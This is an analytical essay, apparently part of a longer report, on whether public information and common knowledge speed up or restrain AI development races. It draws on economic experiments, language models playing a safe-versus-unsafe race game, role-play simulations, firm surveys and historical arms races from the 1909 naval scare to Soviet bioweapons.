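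Making Y public lowered the point at which groups succeeded by only 2.45 points on average, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. It did not make groups less predictable, although the theory allows many stable cutoffs when Y is common knowledge. According to Heinemann and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between public and private information.

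In the public sessions, students behaved roughly as if each of the others had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. Heinemann and colleagues warn that they chose this figure after seeing the data. It is more optimistic than the 50% chance that leads to the theoretical cutoff. If two labs in the stag hunt with a harm d each believed the other had a two-thirds chance of holding back, they would hold back whenever d was above 0, not just when it was above 0.5.

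Common knowledge made far more difference to the butchers and bakers than to Heinemann's students. One likely reason is that a butcher or baker with private knowledge had no idea whether the partner knew anything, whereas the students all knew that the others had a reading close to the truth. The students also made 160 decisions each and saw the results after every ten, so they could learn what the group would do without reasoning about each other's beliefs. Developers that already know roughly what their rivals know, and have watched them respond to similar news, might likewise gain little from a public announcement.

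### When a lead is visible

In *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021), Abbink, Dong and Huang gave players a reason to fear each other. The 228 students played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, each player earned a few Australian dollars and could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, either player could pay AU$1.50 to strike the other.

If a player with more rockets struck, the other lost all past earnings and 90 percent of future earnings. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both, and if the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker. Striking earned the attacker nothing, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would neither arm nor attack.

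| Condition | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the rocket counts | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Each sees only its own count | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| Counts visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Same head start, with a chance to trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When the counts were visible and both players started with nothing, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs. The leader struck in 13 of those pairs, immediately in nine. When the counts were hidden, one player gained a lead in 16 pairs, but no leader exploited it. The only three strikes in that condition ruined both players, and one was a mistake.

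This supports Baliga and Sjöström's argument that doubt about whether a country has weapons can partly substitute for the weapons themselves. But players who couldn't see each other's rockets bought about as many as players who could, so secrecy didn't save money.

The experiment compares counts that are common knowledge with counts that are hidden, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from higher-order beliefs. To strike safely, a leader only needs to know that it is ahead, which it could also learn by spying. Higher-order beliefs may explain why it would want to strike. In an earlier game by Abbink and de Haan, which Abbink and colleagues build on, up to 80 percent of participants struck out of fear, although they could gain no money by it.

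In this experiment, a lead was dangerous because the leader could use it to disable the other player. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the danger is greatest when two teams discover that they are level. Publishing AI capabilities could create either danger, depending on whether a lead only helps a developer finish first or also lets it or its government attack a rival safely.

### A disaster with a known or unknown threshold

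Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a disaster cost every member €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

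When everyone knew that the group had to contribute 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the disaster. In another 20 groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all 20 suffered the disaster. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance.

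The incentives explain the difference. If a group needs 150 chips and has 149, a student who buys one more pays at most €1 and avoids losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, that chip is worth €0.20 to the student who buys it and €2 to the group. The cheap chips can take the group only to 100, so each chip beyond that costs €1, which puts the group in a prisoner's dilemma.

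Students were also less likely to keep their promises when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, but with an unknown one, most contributed less. Groups facing an unknown threshold proposed targets averaging about 167 chips and pledged nearly as much, but contributed fewer than 80.

Everyone in these groups knew the range within which the danger could begin, and knew that the others had been told it. The groups failed even though the danger was common knowledge, because no one knew exactly where it began. This counts against the idea that AI developers will stop once they all openly acknowledge a risk of catastrophe, since nobody knows what level of capability would cause one.

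Better evidence could still help if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds enough. With the payoffs above, buying one more €1 chip benefits the buyer only if that range is narrower than about 16 chips. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behavior changed sharply around a dividing line of this kind. An AI evaluation that slightly reduced the uncertainty might therefore change nothing, while a further small reduction could make restraint possible.

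However, the students each contributed only once, all at the same time. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can see when another firm stops and can respond, so they can end a race even though they don't know when disaster will strike.

### From students to companies and governments

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers playing for small sums. Companies and governments have far more at stake, so they would presumably think harder and hire experts, but expertise may not help much. Bolander and colleagues also tested 80 students taking a course on artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems, who had already studied how people reason about one another. These students lost less per round than the online players, but they too kept going to the canteen when they arrived early. They weren't playing for money, so the result doesn't show what experts would do when the stakes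 are high.

The ease with which people recognize a public event probably transfers better to executives and officials. Their response is harder to predict, because a volunteer who hears the loudspeaker can decide alone to cooperate, while a chief executive may have to persuade a board and investors, and a president may face a hostile legislature. A rival that knows the leader is convinced still has to guess whether the leader will prevail. In Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with a known threshold, both disasters happened because a single member gave much less than promised.

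Repetition helped Heinemann's students, who had several rounds to learn how their groups behaved. It could also help AI companies learn how rivals respond to a new model or a safety warning, but they can't rehearse a decision to stop before a catastrophe.

The greatest difference may be in verification. Participants had good reason to believe the loudspeaker messages, the rocket counts and the threshold, because the experimenter had no stake in the outcome. An AI company that announces a dangerous capability or a pause does have a stake, so its rivals can have common knowledge of the announcement but disagree about whether it is true.

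## Experiments and simulation games about races

Researchers have since put people, language models and role-playing teams in races that, unlike the games in the previous section, ask players to trade safety for speed. These races mostly hold fixed what players know about each other, so their results may come from competition itself rather than from that knowledge. Two experiments with real firms did vary what firms knew about their rivals, but the firms were deciding whether to use AI, not racing to build it.

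### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

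The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the condition, for players who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for players who had chosen it half the time.

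These rules give the following expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Highest risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a Safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

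At the two higher levels of risk, the players do far better if both stay Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, much as the smallest lead guarantees victory in *Racing to the Precipice*. There is no such dilemma at the lowest level, because two players who are always Unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always Safe.

The main analysis covers 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the highest risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they weren't. People's appetite for risk, measured by an earlier choice among gambles, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

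The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han examined this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the statistical model they had planned beforehand, the effect is smaller and falls just short of significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, and those differences may explain part of the apparent imitation.

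Being behind had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so laggards took more risks. When both had just chosen Unsafe, each step of lead raised the estimated odds by about 23 percent. This may be because reckless players tend to get ahead. The payoffs also push laggards toward recklessness. In the game, a player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback and earns 1.4 units more in every round by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real AI lab that was far behind could still cause a disaster.

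Both players always saw each other's moves, accumulated risk and progress, and were told in the instructions that they saw the same information, so their positions were close to common knowledge. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behavior, but they did not test a condition without it. If people imitate the moves they see, transparency could spread either restraint or racing, depending on how the race begins.

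Other race experiments suggest that how players respond to being behind depends heavily on the payoffs. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players also had complete information, but those who were behind invested the least in research and those who were level invested the most. Going faster there meant investing more, whereas in the AI race the faster option also paid more in every round. The patent result broadly fits Kocourek's model, in which a rival's lead discourages a firm that is behind.

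*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* reports two experiments that varied competition by changing how much firms could earn while they were tied. Fiercer competition made tied firms invest more in research and laggards invest less, particularly when time was short. Leaders, laggards and tied firms can therefore behave differently without any change in what they know.

### Language models in the same race

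In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment. The table shows six of the models. The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was about as reckless as the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of the next choice |
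|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of moves, and the human players used all of them. Every race Claude Opus 5 played fitted one of only two patterns.

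Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Judging by the earnings above, two players trying to maximize their combined earnings would always choose Unsafe at the 10 percent risk level and always choose Safe at the other two. Across the three levels, they would choose Unsafe an average of 33 percent of the time, the same as the model. This policy may be easier to sustain between two copies of one model, which reason alike, than between two strangers.

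The models' caution also depended on their instructions. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence describing the company's executive to the prompt. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If AI companies took strategic advice from models, a rival who knew which model a company used would still have to guess how the company had prompted it.

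It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison, which recalled the rules correctly in 97 percent of tests but worked out how a move changed the race in only 22 percent. The main comparison also relied largely on small, cheap models, so it is weak evidence about how the most capable ones would play. Because every model could see its rival's past moves, the study can't show whether hiding those moves would make the models more or less cautious.

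### Secrecy and trust in role-playing games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide up their research effort and take up to two other actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. They commit to these choices without seeing what the other teams have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret afterwards.

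*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who had run 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and the success of a secret project often depended on whether its owners could keep hackers out. A team that stole secrets undetected knew what its rival could do, but the rival was unaware of this.

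Deception was common too. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the most capable AI and keep advancing it in secret. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority in their own research.

The pace of progress regularly surprised governments, whose policies mostly reacted to problems that companies had already created. Rivals often opened talks only near the end of the game and usually failed to agree under time pressure. When they reached a hurried deal, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. The best outcomes came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

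Even when all research was public, the technology companies in the game almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. This conflicts with Gan's model, in which sharing all findings slows the labs down because none can get ahead. The results may differ because the players were competing for a different prize. In the game, several companies might use a published breakthrough to build the most advanced AI, so publishing it could make them rush to finish first.

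The players were better informed than most experimental subjects. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They still raced, even though they knew about the danger and were playing with others who knew about it. But they were acting out roles, and may have raced because they thought real executives and presidents would.

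The games are suggestive evidence at best about how information affects races. Nobody assigned some groups to play openly and others in secret, so the facilitators couldn't separate the effects of secrecy from those of rivalry. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments that failed to act early. The facilitators had helped design the game and decided how players' actions turned out, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

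*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used language models instead of human players. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. As in Intelligence Rising, both sides chose their moves at the same time and had to anticipate each other. The scenarios concerned nuclear war rather than an AI race. They differed in the source of pressure, such as a hard deadline or the fear of a first strike.

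### Telling firms about their rivals

Firms often misjudge how far their rivals have got with AI, so researchers can test how they react when they find out. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, added an experiment to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of companies. About 3,000 firms estimated the share of similar companies using robotics or AI, and their guesses were on average 24.6 percentage points too low. The survey then gave a random half of the firms the actual figure for their industry and size, based on the previous year's answers.

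The new figure changed what firms expected of their rivals, but changed their own plans for only one of the technologies.

| Outcome for 2027 | Firms not given the figure | Effect of the figure, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of rivals using AI or robotics | 19.3% | +8.1 |
| Firms planning to use robotics | 37.6% | +6.7 |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 |
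| Firms planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 |

The effect on robotics is statistically significant (p = 0.029), while neither effect on AI is. Cullen and colleagues can't rule out modest increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI. They suggest two reasons why AI plans may have responded less. About half of the firms already intended to use AI, which left less room for an increase. And most firms that had adopted AI were still experimenting with it, so their rivals may have seen less need to follow. The survey also gave firms a single figure for both technologies, so firms couldn't tell how many of their rivals were using AI.

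The robotics result also needs some caution because it concerns intentions, which firms may not carry out. According to the study's registry entry, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the researchers also registered the study after collecting and analyzing these answers, so they did not commit publicly to their analysis beforehand.

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries, did find an effect on planned AI investment. The firms underestimated the share of similar companies that had invested in AI by 14 percentage points for their own country and by 7 points for Germany, France and Italy. Learning the true figures raised the share of investment they expected to spend on AI over the next year from 8.33 to 10.13 percent (p < 0.001). This makes it less likely that the weak result in Italy reflects something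 special about AI.

Each extra percentage point of expected AI investment by similar firms at home raised a firm's own planned AI share by 0.57 points, while beliefs about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect. Baumann and colleagues suggest that foreign firms may be less direct competitors, or that their choices may be less informative about whether AI would be profitable at home. The result is weak evidence that American AI companies ignore Chinese ones, because the leading AI developers compete much more directly across borders.

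Both experiments isolate the effect of information, because firms faced the same competition whether or not they received the figures. In both, firms that learned their rivals were further along planned to do more themselves. This supports the concern that revealing progress can speed up a race. However, adopting a useful technology has none of the catastrophic risk that might make an AI developer want to stop, so the experiments provide little evidence about how news of danger would affect restraint.

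### What a public announcement might have added

Neither experiment created common knowledge, because each firm received the figures privately, while answering its own questionnaire. The European interviewers also told firms that they had been "randomly selected" to hear the figures, which gave those firms reason to think that their rivals might not have heard them.

The Italian response gives a rough idea of how much a public announcement could have added. Cullen and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected adoption by rivals made a firm 0.704 points more likely to plan on using robotics. If all the firms had heard the figures together, each might have expected its rivals' plans to rise by 6.7 points as well, which would have added another 0.704 × 6.7 = 4.7 points to its own. Expecting rivals to make the same adjustment would have added 3.3 points more, and so on.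 If firms had followed this reasoning to its end, their plans for robotics would have risen by 6.7/(1 − 0.704), or about 23 points, in total.

That figure is probably far too high. Few managers would reason through so many steps, and not every motive for following rivals would compound in this way. A firm may follow its rivals because it fears falling behind, or because their choices suggest that the technology is worth having. Only the fear would compound, because rivals that reacted to the same announcement would provide no new evidence of how useful robots are. If fear of falling behind accounted for half of the response, the total increase would be about 10 points.

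Firms seem to have been motivated by both learning and competition. Cullen and colleagues found effects even among firms with little competition, which suggests that firms were partly learning from each other. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response where domestic markets were less concentrated, which suggests that competition mattered too. AI developers that already know the technology is valuable would have less to learn from a rival's investment, so more of their response would come from competition, and a public announcement could add more to that response.

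Measuring higher-order beliefs directly would require asking firms what their rivals believe, whereas these surveys asked what their rivals did. A 2021 study by Coibion and co-authors, which Baumann and colleagues cite, examined what firms in New Zealand thought other firms expected inflation to be. An equivalent survey about AI would ask people at one lab how dangerous they think their counterparts at another lab consider the next generation of models. Comparing their answers with what those counterparts believe would show whether labs underestimate each other's worries, as firms in the surveys above underestimated each other's use of AI.

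## Arms races driven by false or one-sided beliefs

Nobody has yet compared what AI labs believe about their rivals with what those rivals think and can do. Historians can make that comparison for some past arms races because governments have opened many of their files. In each of the four cases below, at least one side spent heavily because of a false belief about its rival.

### The naval scare of 1909

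In 1908 Germany passed a law to start building four large warships a year for the next four years. Britain, then the leading naval power, had planned only two for that year. Both countries were building dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that had made earlier ones obsolete. Germany's law was public, but the British began to suspect that Germany was secretly building ahead of that schedule.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces the suspicion to several sources. From October 1908, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had promised contracts for two ships of the 1909 program about six months early. A shipyard in Danzig refused to let in Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers, but he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work under way on a battleship that should not yet have been under contract. Dawson also reported that Krupp,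 the main German gunmaker, was buying about as much nickel for six months as the principal British arms firms together used in a year.

The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now expected 17 and thought 21 were possible, while Britain would have 18 by then. Germany actually had 10 that spring.

Most of the reports were accurate. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, and said he did it to get a better price. But he had not asked for the ships to be delivered any sooner. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, while the head of British naval intelligence thought they might do it in little more than two years. British visitors had seen the excellent workshops but knew little about the navy's cumbersome purchasing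 system or the slow supply of armor plate.

Each side also misjudged the other's sincerity. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, describes how the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, gave the German ambassador the alarming projections in early January. Tirpitz suspected that people in London who wanted a big navy were arranging the scare, and he waited until mid-March to say that Germany would have only 13 ships, and not until late 1912. By then the British had caught him ordering ships ahead of schedule, which he had always denied doing, and many did not believe him. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

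Some historians share Tirpitz's suspicion. Nicholas Lambert has argued that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money. Seligmann's evidence makes this hard to accept for 1909. One admiral gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, and an internal navy handbook still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913, long after the budget fight. Other historians have thought Tirpitz really was trying to build faster. Sondhaus answers them with construction dates showing that Germany started only one ship early, by a month. Britain had also started a battleship two months before its budget year began.

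The cabinet agreed to order four ships at once and four more if Germany's actions required them. Grey defended this plan in the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Vote of Censure*. He accepted Germany's assurances but pointed out that they described only its present intentions. Germany could honestly intend not to speed up shipbuilding and still stockpile guns and turrets that would let it do so later. He added that a lack of information might itself be a reason to build. In July the government asked for the other four ships too, partly because Austria-Hungary and Italy had begun building dreadnoughts.

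Accurate intelligence would probably have delayed some of these ships without ending the race. Grey told Parliament that Germany's published program would eventually give it 33 dreadnoughts and that Britain would have to build a new and stronger fleet in any case, with only the timing in question. The British were also right about Germany's purpose. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (Defence-in-Depth, 2016) notes that secret German documents stated the aim of challenging British sea power.

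The mistake even helped Britain. By the spring of 1911 it had 27 large modern warships built or under construction, compared with Germany's 17. Tirpitz had come close to admitting in May 1909 that Germany had lost the race.

### The failed exchange of naval information

In March 1909 Grey suggested that each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards, but Germany refused. According to Sondhaus, Tirpitz didn't mind revealing how many ships he was building but wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs.

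Grey then proposed in Parliament that the two navies exchange figures on spending and construction. Assurances had been passing from the German navy through the German Foreign Office, the ambassador and Grey to the Admiralty. Grey argued that such a chain would never end suspicion, and that each navy had to be able to say that it knew the facts. Mutual inspections would have come close to creating common knowledge, since each side would have seen the other's ships and known that the other had seen its own.

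1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* describes how Germany, too, feared a sudden attack by Britain, a fear that Grey called "a most wild apprehension". Exchanging building figures would have done little to calm it, because the Germans were afraid of what Britain might do with ships whose numbers were already known.

The German chancellor later accepted the idea of exchanging information but rejected limits on arms, because no country could be sure that its neighbor was not secretly exceeding them. Grey replied that removing distrust could reduce spending even without such limits (Hansard, 6 April 1911). *How Britain Strove for Peace*, a British pamphlet from 1914, blames the failure of the talks on Germany, which it says never answered a final British memorandum of January 1912. But the pamphlet is wartime propaganda, and Winston Churchill, who by then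 ran the Admiralty, was still telling Parliament that negotiations were in progress (Hansard, 1 April 1912).

The failure affected British views of Germany. In *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, Seligmann (2024) describes a British attaché who promoted the exchange so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him. After the effort collapsed, he became increasingly suspicious of Tirpitz.

An exchange might have prevented another scare, but it would not have settled the wider dispute. By the end of 1909, Tirpitz was prepared to accept 15 British ships for every ten German ones, and the Admiralty wanted 16, so they were close to agreement on numbers. But Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain would not abandon France and Russia.

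### The German atomic bomb

American and British leaders built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had started uranium research two years before the Americans, and Germany had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which could be used in a reactor. American officials thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. Unless they had firm evidence otherwise, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them.

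The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never went beyond research. What they thought the Allies were doing is much less clear. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb doesn't prove it was ignorant of the Allied project, since officials may have received reports and disbelieved them. When German physicists held in England heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, some at first refused to believe it, which suggests that they thought no one was ahead of them.

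The secrecy meant to keep the Germans ignorant also made the Americans' mistake harder to correct. The project's leaders could not tell military intelligence officers anything about atomic energy, so those officers didn't know what signs of German progress to look for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, set up a mission called Alsos to find out how far Germany had progressed. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers captured in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, as he later recalled in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

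The discovery did not slow the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

Fear of a German bomb explains why the project began and why it was so urgent, but not why the Americans finished it. The project had gained another purpose before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. In September 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Some historians add that American leaders were already thinking about its effect on the Soviet Union. Accounts often attribute the project's completion to momentum, and the money already spent surely had some influence as well.

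### Soviet boasts and American estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then greatly exaggerated how many missiles he had. In November 1959 he said a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The United States had far more long-range bombers, and Khrushchev hoped the exaggeration would help him force the Western powers out of Berlin.

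American politicians began to talk of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. Official estimates of Soviet missile numbers were also high, and they fell sharply only when the forecast date was near.

| American intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
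| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 at the time |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time |
| Number usually given today for 1961 | 4 |

In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric, who was Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, said that the missile gap rested on estimates of Soviet goals and plans, not on actual capabilities. The Admiralty had made a similar leap in 1909, when it inferred the number of ships Germany would finish from the size of its workshops.

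American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but most of the country remained unseen. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not publish his evidence without admitting to the flights, which ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. That August, a Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, satellites had photographed most of the areas where analysts expected to find ICBMs and had revealed only a few launch sites. The first Soviet ICBM was so large and slow to prepare that the Soviet Union had deployed few and chosen to wait for a better one.

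Some officials changed their minds before the intelligence agencies did. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had decided by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favor. McNamara said so to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on a Soviet lead. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes Republicans denouncing that claim as the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". But the intelligence estimate of that June still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 or more, so Gilpatric may have remembered being more certain than he was.

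### Telling Moscow that Washington knew

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and 96 missiles on submarines. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by attacking first. He added that Americans could see through the Iron Curtain well enough that they didn't have to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In another part of his 1986 interview, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech had two aims, one to influence the Soviet Union over Berlin and the other concerning America's NATO allies.

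Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from Gilpatric's speech that Washington knew too, and his allies and critics learned it at the same time. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, American officials also showed NATO allies pictures in briefings that they expected Soviet spies to hear about. Without the briefings, Khrushchev might have wondered whether Gilpatric was bluffing too. The Soviet defense minister moved up his speech at a Communist Party congress to October 23 so he could reply, which showed the Americans that Moscow had received the message.

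Supporters of the speech argue that it made deterrence more stable. Khrushchev's threats over Berlin depended partly on American uncertainty about his missiles, and a leader who knows his opponent has seen through his bluff has less reason to risk a confrontation. The timing of events supports this argument only modestly. Khrushchev dropped his year-end deadline for a Berlin settlement on October 17, four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin six days after it.

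Critics argue that the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Michael Beschloss and the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein have suggested that it humiliated Khrushchev and made it more urgent for him to fix his weakness. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's model of deliberate ambiguity, because once Khrushchev could no longer bluff about missiles he did not have, he needed real ones. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba.

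Yet Khrushchev had other reasons to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. He wanted to protect the island after an American-backed invasion in April 1961, and to answer American missiles in Turkey. He would also have been short of ICBMs without Gilpatric's speech. Gilpatric himself, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called the deployment an important tactical step and not a major strategic one. The speech probably added to Khrushchev's motives, but there is little reason to think it was decisive.

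The speech is a weaker explanation for the long Soviet build-up that followed, which took the Soviet Union past the United States in ICBMs by about 1970. Kennedy had asked for more missiles in March 1961, and the expansion continued after the gap had vanished, until the United States had 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known more about Soviet plans. If McNamara was right, Khrushchev's bluff harmed the Soviet Union more than its exposure did, because the bluff encouraged the Americans to build the missiles that his successors tried to match.

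### Soviet biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States shut down its program to produce them. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a convention that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program. Alibek, a former senior official in the program, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the expansion began when Moscow endorsed the convention. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on these weapons under civilian cover.

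Soviet officials seem to have believed the Americans were cheating too. The main evidence comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for more than a decade. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they concluded that the Soviet Union increased its production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because officials wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

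American agencies had encouraged this belief. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive program. Other parts of the American government did not know about these messages, which continued while American diplomats negotiated a ban that the United States intended to keep.

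Accounts differ on how much difference the deception made. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake", but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports their conclusion cautiously, saying that the messages may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own program.

The deception probably helped Soviet officials justify a larger program, but it can't explain why the program existed, because it was already decades old. Most of its later research followed paths visible in American work before 1969, some of which the Pentagon had carelessly published, so the Soviet Union was copying real American research as well as reacting to an imaginary program. Officials who wanted to break the convention also had a motive to believe that the United States was breaking it.

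Better information also did not end the program quickly. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and described it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that Soviet officials kept concealing the program even after Britain and the United States protested. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. By then the institutes, careers and secrets that had grown up around the program did more to keep it going than the belief that America was cheating.

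### Why the mistakes were hard to correct

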